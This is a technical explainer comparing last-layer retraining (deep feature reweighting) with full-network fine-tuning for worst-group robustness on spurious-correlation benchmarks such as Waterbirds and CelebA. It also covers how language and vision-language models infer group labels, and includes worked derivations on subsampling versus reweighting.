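# Last-layer retraining versus full fine-tuning when groups are inferred from language

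## What goes wrong, and what are the two repairs?

A classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenery from another: ocean or lake for a water background, bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves four combinations of very unequal size:

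- landbirds on land: 3,498 images
- waterbirds on water: 1,057 images
- landbirds on water: 184 images
- waterbirds on land: 56 images

A rule that used only the background would give the right class for 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and the wrong class for every bird in the last two rows.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on this data. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst combination. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 98.1% and 74.9% for the same architecture, so the severity of the failure depends a good deal on the details of training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports accuracy on all four combinations for a single recent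 run: 99.7% for landbirds on land, 93.6% for waterbirds on water, 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land.

Kumar's overall accuracy of 85.8% and the 97.3% figure are averaged differently. Kumar takes an unweighted average over the test images, which show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues after them, weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data. Weighted that way, Kumar's model scores 97.0%, close to the 97.3%.

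Some papers assign the image counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues list them in an order that gives 3,498 to waterbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same assignment in a table. The 95% figure is the same either way, so it can't reveal the error. But Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land, and the group counts in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) agree. Waterbirds on land are therefore both the rarest group in training and the one on which Kumar's model does worst.

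### Terms

The bird is the *core feature*, the property that determines the class. The background is the *spurious feature*, which correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A *group* consists of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A *minority group* is rare in training and lacks the usual link between class and spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset has two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy across the groups.

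Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its class and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The formula does not include groups. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of the terms in the sum, so a model can predict their classes poorly with little effect on the average loss.

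A large enough network can also reach zero loss on those 56 images without learning a rule that works on new images of waterbirds in forests. Kumar suggests that it memorizes the images individually. When Kumar blurred the training images of a fully trained model, the predicted class changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. This is consistent with memorization, but also with a simpler explanation, that heavy blur removes the bird's detail and leaves the background colour, which in a minority group points to the wrong class.

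### The two repairs

A classification network has two parts. The *feature extractor* $\phi$, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input into a list of numbers, its features. The final linear layer multiplies those features by a table of weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, which gives one score per class:

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

*Last-layer retraining* freezes the ERM-trained $\phi$ and fits a new $W$ and $b$, usually on a *held-out set*, which is labelled data not used to train the feature extractor. *Full-network retraining* updates $\phi$, $W$ and $b$ together under an objective that uses the groups.

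The best-known form of last-layer retraining is *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues. It retrains the last layer on held-out data in which every group is equally represented. The best-known form of full fine-tuning is *group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds. It trains the whole network while putting most weight on the group with the highest current loss.

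### The four benchmarks

Comparisons of the two repairs rely heavily on Waterbirds and three other datasets. Image experiments usually start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and text experiments from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Both models are old, but Hill and colleagues repeated their image experiments with a small transformer, Swin-Tiny, and found the same patterns.

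| Benchmark | Class | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group | ERM accuracy: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | entailment with negation: 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% / 65.7% |
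| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned: 12,731 (4.7%) | 92.1% / 55.6% |

The accuracies in the first three rows are those of Sagawa and colleagues, and the last row's are those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. Men make up about 6% of the blond people in its training data but almost half of the people who are not blond, so blond men are its only real minority group. Hill and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any group that is not the largest in its class, and therefore also count the 66,874 men without blond hair.

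In MultiNLI each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Unlike in the other datasets in the table, the classes are equally common. The misleading cue is a negation word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence, because 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions. Splitting each of the three classes by whether the second sentence contains a negation word gives six groups.

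CivilComments has the weakest link between class and spurious feature. Of the training comments that mention an identity (a gender, race or religion, for example), 16% are toxic, against 8% of the rest. Much of the dataset's imbalance is between the classes, since only 11% of all comments are toxic. Researchers score it in two ways. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into a single yes-or-no feature, which gives the four groups behind the counts in the table. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection from which most researchers get the data, pairs each of eight identities with each label, which gives 16 groups. A comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to more than one of these groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group. The 55.6% in the table is a 16-group score, so it is not comparable with four-group scores.

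*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), which compared the worst-group accuracies of many methods across datasets, suggests that results on one of these datasets do not carry over very far to another. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, so better results on Waterbirds alone are weak evidence for either repair.

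The training data in Waterbirds are skewed, but the validation data are balanced across backgrounds, which affects nearly every comparison later on. The validation set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The test set follows the same design, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background by the count in *SwordBench* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues balanced both sets so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, which was possible only because they were making the images themselves. They warned that in ordinary use the validation data would be as skewed as the training data. This is true of CelebA, where blond men are 0.9% of both.

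Last-layer retraining often uses the validation set as its held-out data. On Waterbirds, this gives it 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the whole training set, and waterbirds on water don't outnumber them as they do in training. If it then beats a full-network method that had only the training set, part of its advantage comes from the data. Hill and colleagues avoid this by holding out 20% of the training set instead. Even the validation set is not balanced in the sense that DFR requires, because it has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Reducing every group to the size of the smallest leaves 532 images.

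### From a description to a retrained model

Both repairs, in their standard form, require knowing which group an example belongs to. The class is already known, so only the value of the spurious feature is missing, but somebody has to notice that feature before anyone can label it. Language models and vision-language models can now do much of the noticing and labeling. The process has three steps: describe the failure in words, use the description to give each example a group label, and retrain with those labels. An *inferred group label* is one that a model assigns from such a description, without a human annotator.

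Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, captioned the Waterbirds and CelebA validation images that an ERM classifier got wrong and extracted the words that recurred often. These included "forest" and "bamboo" for Waterbirds and "man" for the blond class of CelebA. They turned the words into short prompts and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to assign each image to its best-matching prompt. They then trained the full network with Group DRO, using the resulting labels.

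In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) inferred the labels in a similar way but retrained only the final layer. They gave a large language model sentences typical of the images that the classifier got right, and asked it which attributes the classifier might depend on. For waterbirds, one answer was water. This method looks for attributes missing from the failures, whereas Kim and colleagues look for attributes present in them, but "no water" and "bamboo" pick out much the same birds. Ghosh and colleagues then used a similarity score to mark each attribute as present or absent in each image. For each attribute, they built a balanced held-out set and retrained a separate final layer on it, which gave them several to choose from at test time.

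So the same kind of description can be used for either repair. The two studies can't show which repair is better, because they also differ in how they find the words and assign the labels.

The choice depends first on whether the features $\phi(x)$ carry enough information about the bird. If they do, a new final layer can use it and there is little reason to retrain the rest of the network, but no choice of $W$ can recover information that is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues hold that ERM usually learns the core feature and that the problem is the weight the final layer gives it.

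It also depends on how accurate the labels are, because even a low error rate can mislabel much of a small group. Suppose a model mistakes the background in one image out of twenty. In the Waterbirds training set, it would move about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water into the group "waterbirds on land". That group would keep about 53 of its own 56 images, so about half of its images would be wrong. In the validation set, the same error rate would put about 7 wrong images in the group beside 126 right ones. The same labelling model can therefore give much less accurate labels to a repair that uses the training set than to one that uses the validation set.

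The last consideration is cost. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, while Group DRO needs one for every training example. For CelebA, that means 19,867 labels in the validation set for DFR and 162,770 for Group DRO. This difference mattered a lot when people had to do the labelling, but it matters less when the labels are inferred. More of the cost then comes from training the network, often several times to find settings that work.

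## How does a description become a group label?

Group DRO and DFR can't directly use a description such as "the classifier fails on waterbirds in bamboo forests", because they need a group label on every image they use. Kim and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both use CLIP to help find the failures and produce the labels. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The better a text fits an image, the smaller the angle between their embeddings. Below, $u(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of an image $x$ and $v(t)$ is its embedding of a text $t$. Both have length 1, so the dot product $u(x)\cdot v(t)$ is the cosine of the angle between them.

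*Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) lists several other methods that name biases in words, including one that first splits the feature space into subgroups and then describes them.

### Bias-to-Text: from captions to keywords

Bias-to-Text (B2T), a method by Kim and colleagues, works on one class at a time. It starts with the validation images that the classifier gets wrong, because the network may classify nearly all the training images correctly. On Waterbirds, the classifier got about 65 of the 266 validation waterbirds wrong. ClipCap, a captioning model, describes each misclassified image in a sentence, and a keyword-extraction algorithm picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions.

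Captions of bird photographs mention birds whether or not the classifier is right. To filter out such words, B2T gives each keyword $a$ a score, its average similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} u(x)\cdot v(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} u(x)\cdot v(a)$$

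Kim and colleagues keep the keywords that score above 1.0. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scores 2.85 and "bird" scores −0.09. For the blond class of CelebA, "man" scores 1.06 in the main results and 1.22 in the appendix's full list of keywords. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the formula can't give more than 2, and the published scores must be on a larger scale, probably multiplied by 100.

A high-scoring keyword describes images that the classifier gets wrong, so the classifier relies on the opposite feature. For example, "man" indicates that the classifier associates blond hair with women. It was right on 38.2% of the blond images in the "man" subgroup, compared with 86.0% of all blond images. But the score cutoff can miss informative words. Accuracy for "player" was even lower, at 27.8%, yet the word scored only 0.42.

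Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and a measure of how well the classifier does on images that resemble the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are calculated by comparing the same similarities across the same correct and misclassified images. The drop in accuracy on "man" images is more direct evidence.

Once it has the keywords, B2T can label any image, including those in the training set. Each value $k$ of the spurious feature gets its own text prompts $p_k$, and each image gets the value whose prompts fit it best:

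$$\hat{a}(x) = \arg\max_k \; u(x)\cdot v(p_k)$$

For CelebA, one set of prompts contains "man" or "male" and the other contains no gender word, so an image counts as showing a man if adding the word makes the text fit better. For Waterbirds, the prompts are phrases such as "bird on" or "fowl on" followed by a keyword. The group label combines the known class with the background inferred from the keyword, so a waterbird whose best match is "forest" is labeled a waterbird on land.

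A person has to judge that "bamboo", "forest" and "woods" all stand for a land background, because the formulas can't show this. Kim and colleagues present B2T as an aid to people who look for biases, not as a replacement for them.

### LADDER: from features to hypotheses

Ghosh and colleagues start from the classifier's own features $\phi(x)$. CLIP's text embeddings are not comparable with these, so LADDER first fits a linear map from one space to the other. Over the $n$ training images, it chooses a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that bring the mapped features as close as possible to CLIP's image embeddings:

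$$\min_{A,c}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert A\phi(x_i) + c - u(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Write $z(x) = A\phi(x) + c$ for the mapped features of an image. For each class, LADDER averages them over the correctly classified validation images and subtracts the average over the misclassified ones:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{correct}} z(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}} z(x)$$

The vector $\Delta$ points towards whatever the successes have and the failures lack. LADDER compares it with the caption of every validation image and, for natural images, retrieves the 200 captions $t$ with the largest $\Delta\cdot v(t)$. The five example captions that Ghosh and colleagues print for landbirds all mention a bamboo forest, while those for waterbirds mention the ocean, a dock and a container ship.

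A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then reads the sentences without seeing any images. The prompt explains that they describe features present in the correct cases and missing from the wrong ones, and asks which attributes the classifier may depend on. Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "water", "land", "gender" and "background" out of the prompt so as not to give the answer away. For each hypothesis $H$, the model also writes a set $T_H$ of five test sentences that describe the attribute in different settings. The similarity score of an image is the dot product of its mapped features with the average embedding of those sentences:

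$$s_H(x) = z(x)\cdot \frac{1}{|T_H|}\sum_{t \in T_H} v(t)$$

The first use of this score is to test the hypothesis that the classifier depends on the attribute. If it does, it should do worse on images with low scores. Ghosh and colleagues count a subset as a failure group when its error rate is at least 10% above the whole class's. In chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, for example, accuracy was about 98% when a chest tube was visible and 31% when it was not. The tube is a treatment for the condition, so it is a misleading cue for diagnosing it.

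The other use is to label images. LADDER treats $s_H$ as a logit, converts it to a probability and marks the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5:

$$\hat{a}_H(x) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_H(x)}} > 0.5, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The probability is above 0.5 exactly when $s_H$ is positive, so the label depends only on the sign of a dot product. This could be a weak point because CLIP's raw similarities between photographs and ordinary sentences are usually positive even when the match is poor, so nearly every image would get the label 1. The rule needs scores centred near zero to separate the images well, but the method's formulas include no step that centres them.

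LADDER's labels also depend on the classifier in a way that B2T's do not, because B2T compares its prompts with CLIP's embedding of the image, whereas LADDER compares its test sentences with the classifier's own features after mapping. An attribute that the classifier relies on should survive the mapping, but one that it has largely discarded may be hard to label.

### Labels for text

Text is often easier to label, because the spurious feature may itself be a word. For MultiNLI, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) gives the usual rule, which is that a sentence pair has the spurious feature if its second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A program can apply this rule without error, but "not" isn't on the list, so "the man is not asleep" counts as having no negation.

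When a short list of words isn't enough, a language model can label each text by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment mentions a religion. It could recognize that "people who pray at the mosque" refers to a religion without naming it. Unlike the word list, it can also answer a clear question incorrectly, so its labels need the same checks as CLIP's.

### How the labels go wrong

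A method may name the wrong attribute. For blond hair in CelebA, the true spurious feature is gender, but the three LADDER hypotheses closest to it include "a black jacket". B2T fails more plainly outside everyday photographs. Given chest X-rays, its captioning model, ClipCap, produced captions about a "broken nose". Specialized captioning models or real radiology reports can help there. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) instead uses heatmaps to focus methods such as B2T on the image regions that most influenced the classifier. In CelebA images that broke the usual link between hair and gender, the heatmaps overlapped more with the face than with the hair.

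An unexpected attribute isn't always clearly wrong. LADDER also proposed that the waterbird classifier depends on whether the bird is flying, and the classifier's accuracy was 97.3% on images LADDER marked as flying and 68.6% on the rest. The classifier may use flight as a second cue, or flight may just be correlated with open water. Waterbirds has human labels only for the background, so worst-group accuracy on the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

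The list of named attributes can also be incomplete. *AGRO* (2022) tests a second cue in MultiNLI, the number of words the two sentences share, which correlates with entailment. Even accurate negation labels do not capture this cue.

Even when the attribute is right, CLIP may label it wrongly on some images. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) named the spurious features themselves instead of discovering them, then had CLIP choose between prompts such as a bird "in a forest" and one "on water". With the larger of two CLIP models, the lowest share of correct labels in any group was 97.1% for gender in CelebA but only 72.0% for background in Waterbirds. The smaller model reached 95.8% and 68.1%. Clustering the larger model's image features without prompts reached only 62.4% and 17.9%, so the prompts do help.

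The Waterbirds figure may be low because CLIP makes the same association as the classifier. A duck may raise an image's score for the "water" prompt even when the bird stands among trees. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning and scoring models can themselves be biased. If CLIP has this bias, the labelling errors would fall mostly on the minority groups.

A description can also cover several attributes at once. LADDER's hypothesis "woman wearing red dress" combines gender, a garment and a colour. Images that don't match it would include women in blue as well as men, and a set balanced on this label would not be balanced on gender. The four-group version of CivilComments used in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) has a single identity label by design, so it has the same problem. A classifier might treat mentions of Muslims and of men very differently, and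 the difference would not be visible from that label.

Descriptions can also be too narrow. In Waterbirds, "bamboo" alone would miss many of the birds in broadleaf forests, so it helps to use several keywords for each background.

### Precision and recall

A single accuracy figure can hide these errors, but precision and recall show them. *Precision* is the share of images marked as minority that actually belong to the minority group. *Recall* is the share of the minority group's images that are marked as minority.

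$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly marked as minority}}{\text{all marked as minority}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly marked as minority}}{\text{all in the minority group}}$$

The table applies them to the earlier example, a model that mistakes the background of one waterbird in twenty.

| Waterbirds in the | On land, marked land | On land, marked water | On water, marked land | On water, marked water | Precision | Recall |
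|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training set | 53 | 3 | 53 | 1,004 | 50% | 95% |
| validation set | 126 | 7 | 7 | 126 | 95% | 95% |

Precision is lower in the training set because waterbirds on water outnumber those on land there by 19 to 1.

The figures of Jiang and colleagues are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the 72.0% describes waterbirds on land, recall for that group is 72%, and precision could still be high. If it describes waterbirds on water, the model would wrongly mark 296 of the 1,057 in the training set as on land. Precision for waterbirds on land could then be no higher than 16%, even if the model found all 56 real ones.

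*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured precision and recall on the Waterbirds training set, though for labels inferred from a classifier's errors rather than from a description. It removed class information from CLIP's image features, trained a classifier on what was left so that the classifier would rely on the background, and marked the images the classifier got wrong. This method marked 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4% recall) and about 57 other images (44.3% precision). In the same comparison, *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the errors of an ordinary ERM classifier, had almost as high a recall (78.6%) but a precision of only 24.1%.

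The usual evaluations of B2T and LADDER don't provide these numbers. Kim and colleagues report curves that show how well B2T ranks minority images above the others in their class, across all possible cutoffs. If the group is small enough, a good ranking can still have low precision at the cutoff actually used. Ghosh and colleagues report precision for only the ten images that most clearly belong to each predicted failure group, which leaves out the doubtful images near the cutoff, where most mistakes are likely.

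### Which images need labels

DFR, from Kirichenko and colleagues, runs the held-out images through the frozen network, saves the features and fits a logistic regression to them, so it needs at most 1,199 group labels on Waterbirds. LADDER uses held-out data the same way but needs a separate yes-or-no label for each hypothesis, so the number of labels grows with the number of attributes the language model proposes.

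Marani and colleagues point out that group DRO needs a group label for every training example because it tracks each group's loss throughout training. Kim and colleagues also use worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the training settings and the stopping epoch, so their version of the full-network repair needs group labels for the validation examples too.

Last-layer retraining gets more precise labels from the validation set of Waterbirds because that set is balanced. It has no such advantage on CelebA, where blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set. Jiang and colleagues found that the larger CLIP model mistook gender in at most 2.9% of the images in any group. If a model made that error throughout CelebA, about a third of the images it labelled "blond men" would show women, in the training and validation sets alike.

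## How does last-layer retraining work?

Once the held-out examples have group labels, the repair itself is small, because DFR replaces only the final linear layer.

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the validation set as the held-out data. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer, run the held-out examples through the rest of the network and save their features. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image.
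3. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from every other group.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this balanced sample.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are ten fits, and average their weights.

Subsampling discards a lot of data. On Waterbirds it leaves 532 of the 1,199 validation images. The CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men, so each balanced sample contains 728 of its 19,867 images. When a comment belongs to several groups in the 16-group version of CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues count it in the smallest one.

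With the two classes coded as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, the fit in step 5 minimizes

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $B$ is the balanced sample and $z_i$ holds the rescaled features of example $i$. The logarithm is close to zero when the score $w\cdot z_i+b$ is far from zero and has the same sign as the class. The last term is the L1 penalty, which makes many of the weights exactly zero. On Waterbirds the regression fits 2,048 weights to only 532 images, so without a penalty many different sets of weights could fit those images, often by relying on accidental patterns. Dropping the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

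Averaging makes up for some of the discarded data, because each random sample contains different examples from the large groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% accuracy on the worst group and the average of three reached 88.6%, while averaging more fits added little. An average of linear layers is itself a linear layer, so the retrained network is no larger or slower than the original.

Only the penalty strength $\lambda$ needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set, choose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the full set.

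### A worked example

An example with two features shows why balanced data change the result. Suppose the class $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each $1$ or $-1$, equally often, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they agree in 95% of examples, as bird type and background do in Waterbirds. The network produces a core feature $x_c$, which is $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and a less noisy spurious feature $x_s$, which is $a$ plus noise of variance 0.25.

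Least squares is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression. It chooses the weights that minimize the average of $(y-w_cx_c-w_sx_s)^2$, and setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$2\,w_c+0.9\,w_s=1,\qquad 0.9\,w_c+1.25\,w_s=0.9$$

The 2 and the 1.25 are the variances of the two features, the 0.9 on the left of each equation is the covariance between them, and the right-hand sides are each feature's covariance with the class. The solution is $w_c=0.44/1.69\approx0.26$ and $w_s=0.90/1.69\approx0.53$, so the spurious feature gets about twice the weight of the core feature.

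For an example of class $1$, the score has noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.26^2\times1+0.53^2\times0.25}\approx0.37$. In the majority group, the average score is $0.26+0.53=0.79$, which is 2.13 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 98% of the time. In the minority group, the average score is $0.26-0.53=-0.27$, which is 0.73 standard deviations below zero, so the classifier is right only 23% of the time. By symmetry, the accuracies are the same for class $-1$.

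In a group-balanced sample, $a$ is uncorrelated with $y$, so every 0.9 in the equations becomes zero, leaving $2w_c=1$ and $1.25w_s=0$. The weights are then $w_c=0.5$ and $w_s=0$. The average score is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives 84% accuracy in every group. No other linear rule has higher worst-group accuracy here, because any nonzero weight on $x_s$ moves two of the groups towards the wrong side of the decision boundary and adds noise.

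Last-layer retraining lowers average accuracy on the original mixture of 95% majority and 5% minority examples from 94.6% to 84.1%, because the classifier stops using a cue that was usually right. If all groups were equally common, average accuracy would rise from 61% to 84%.

The loss in average accuracy is smaller on real data. Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR reduced average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments and from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI. The example assumes that the frozen features contain a usable core feature and that the group labels are right. If the labels were wrong, a sample that looked balanced would keep some of the correlation, and $w_s$ would not reach zero.

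### Why use held-out data?

DFR could instead take its balanced sample from the training set. But the network has already fitted those images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and may represent them differently from new images of the same kind. A last layer fitted to the training features would then receive unfamiliar features at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features for Waterbirds and found this shift in the minority groups.

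They also tested the explanation by removing the minority groups from the ERM training data, so the minority training images were new to the network when the last layer was refitted on them. The table gives the worst-group accuracies, all with human group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
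| DFR on training data, minority groups left out of ERM | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| DFR on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

CelebA gives the clearest support. Retraining on its validation set gave a much better last layer than retraining on its training set, even though the validation set has only 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387. Leaving the minority group out of ERM closed this gap completely. On Waterbirds, leaving the minority group out made no real difference, and part of the validation set's advantage there is that it has more minority images.

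Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, and compared last-layer retraining with an ERM network trained on the same total amount of data. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, so new data alone were not enough. Hill and colleagues argue that methods without group labels also work mainly by indirectly improving the balance.

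Hill and colleagues had started from a different idea, that ERM squeezes the training features of each class towards a single point, while held-out features stay spread out. They found no such collapse within the usual length of training. This doesn't rule out the shift that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, because the measure of collapse pools all the examples in a class, so a change in 1% of them would barely affect it.

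Exactly equal representation is not always best either. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the optimal mix containing more of the majority groups.

The balanced set is small, which is another reason to retrain only the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of ResNet-50 on the same kind of data, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, lower than with the last layer alone. Fine-tuning the entire network on the balanced validation data, starting from ImageNet weights, gave 89.3% and 84.4%.

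### Subsampling or weighting?

Instead of discarding examples, one can keep them all and weight each group by the inverse of its size. With $G$ groups, $n_g$ examples in group $g$ and a loss of $\ell_i$ on example $i$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

plus any penalty. Every group then contributes equally to the total. In the worked example this gives the same weights as subsampling, 0.5 and 0, because the weighted covariances equal those of a balanced population. With unlimited data, the choice would not matter.

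How the groups are balanced can matter a lot when data is limited. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on batches that drew equally from every group, which on average has the same effect as weighting. On the CelebA validation set, worst-group accuracy was 67.7% with this method and 88.3% with DFR. On Waterbirds, where the validation set is closer to balanced, the figures were 89.2% and 92.9%. The two methods also fitted the layer differently. The batch version used ten epochs of gradient descent, while DFR averaged penalized regressions. But removing either the penalty or the averaging lowers DFR's accuracy on CelebA by only two or three points, so neither alone explains the 20-point gap.

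Reweighting examples can fail when a linear classifier can get every training example right, which is usually possible when there are more features than examples. All the losses can then shrink towards zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 10 or 100 changes little. If gradient descent runs long enough without a regularization penalty, it approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest examples as far from the boundary as possible, whatever their weights. Subsampling changes the outcome because it removes some of those closest examples.

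Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, illustrate this with an example that has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorized the minority examples by their noise. Subsampling made the classifier use the core feature. Weighting did too, but only with carefully timed early stopping, because worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. When they trained full networks and chose the stopping point by validation worst-group accuracy, the two approaches performed almost equally, with subsampling averaging 78.8% and balanced batches 78.4% over the four benchmarks.

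*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, subsampling can reduce the worst-group error if the distributions have tails, as Gaussians do, but makes no difference for distributions without them, such as uniform ones. A large group drawn from a Gaussian contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small group.

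### Weights that depart from inverse size

The case for subsampling is weaker when the classifier can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse that situation for two Gaussian classes, a squared loss and no penalty. They find that weighting works but that inverse size is not quite the right weight. If the classes have $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ examples and there are $d$ features, their formula for the weight on the minority class simplifies to

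$$\rho=\frac{n_{\text{maj}}-d/2}{n_{\text{min}}-d/2}$$

The usual weight is $n_{\text{maj}}/n_{\text{min}}$. The correction subtracts $d/2$ from each class size, where $d$ is the number of features, which affects the smaller class more. With 800 and 200 examples and 200 features, the weight rises from 4 to 7. If the minority class has no more than $d/2$ examples, no weight can make the two error rates equal.

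Stromberg and colleagues describe the corrected weight as much better than the usual one in a case with these proportions, where each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. Solving their equations for this case gives a smaller gain. The error on the worse class is 9.36% without reweighting or subsampling, 5.65% with the usual weight of 4, and 5.51% with the corrected weight of 7. Subsampling gives 9.12%, hardly better than doing nothing, because it discards 600 of the 1,000 examples. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the data, and little from correcting the weight.

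The analysis doesn't transfer directly to DFR, which has far more features than examples on Waterbirds and relies on a penalty. Stromberg and colleagues handle the excess of features by counting only the directions that together hold 99% of the features' variance. In their CelebA test, where the class was straight hair and 21% of people had it, a ResNet-34 had just three such directions. With 20 retraining examples, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight did much better on the worse class. With 1,000 examples the two weights are nearly the same, so the correction is mainly useful when the minority has few examples. Their formula and tests cover imbalance between classes, although they note that the framework also allows weights on groups.

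### Whitening the features

Counting directions by their variance is risky because the core feature might lie in a direction with little variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the ordinary L2 penalty, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ (the sum of the squared weights), discourages the use of such directions.

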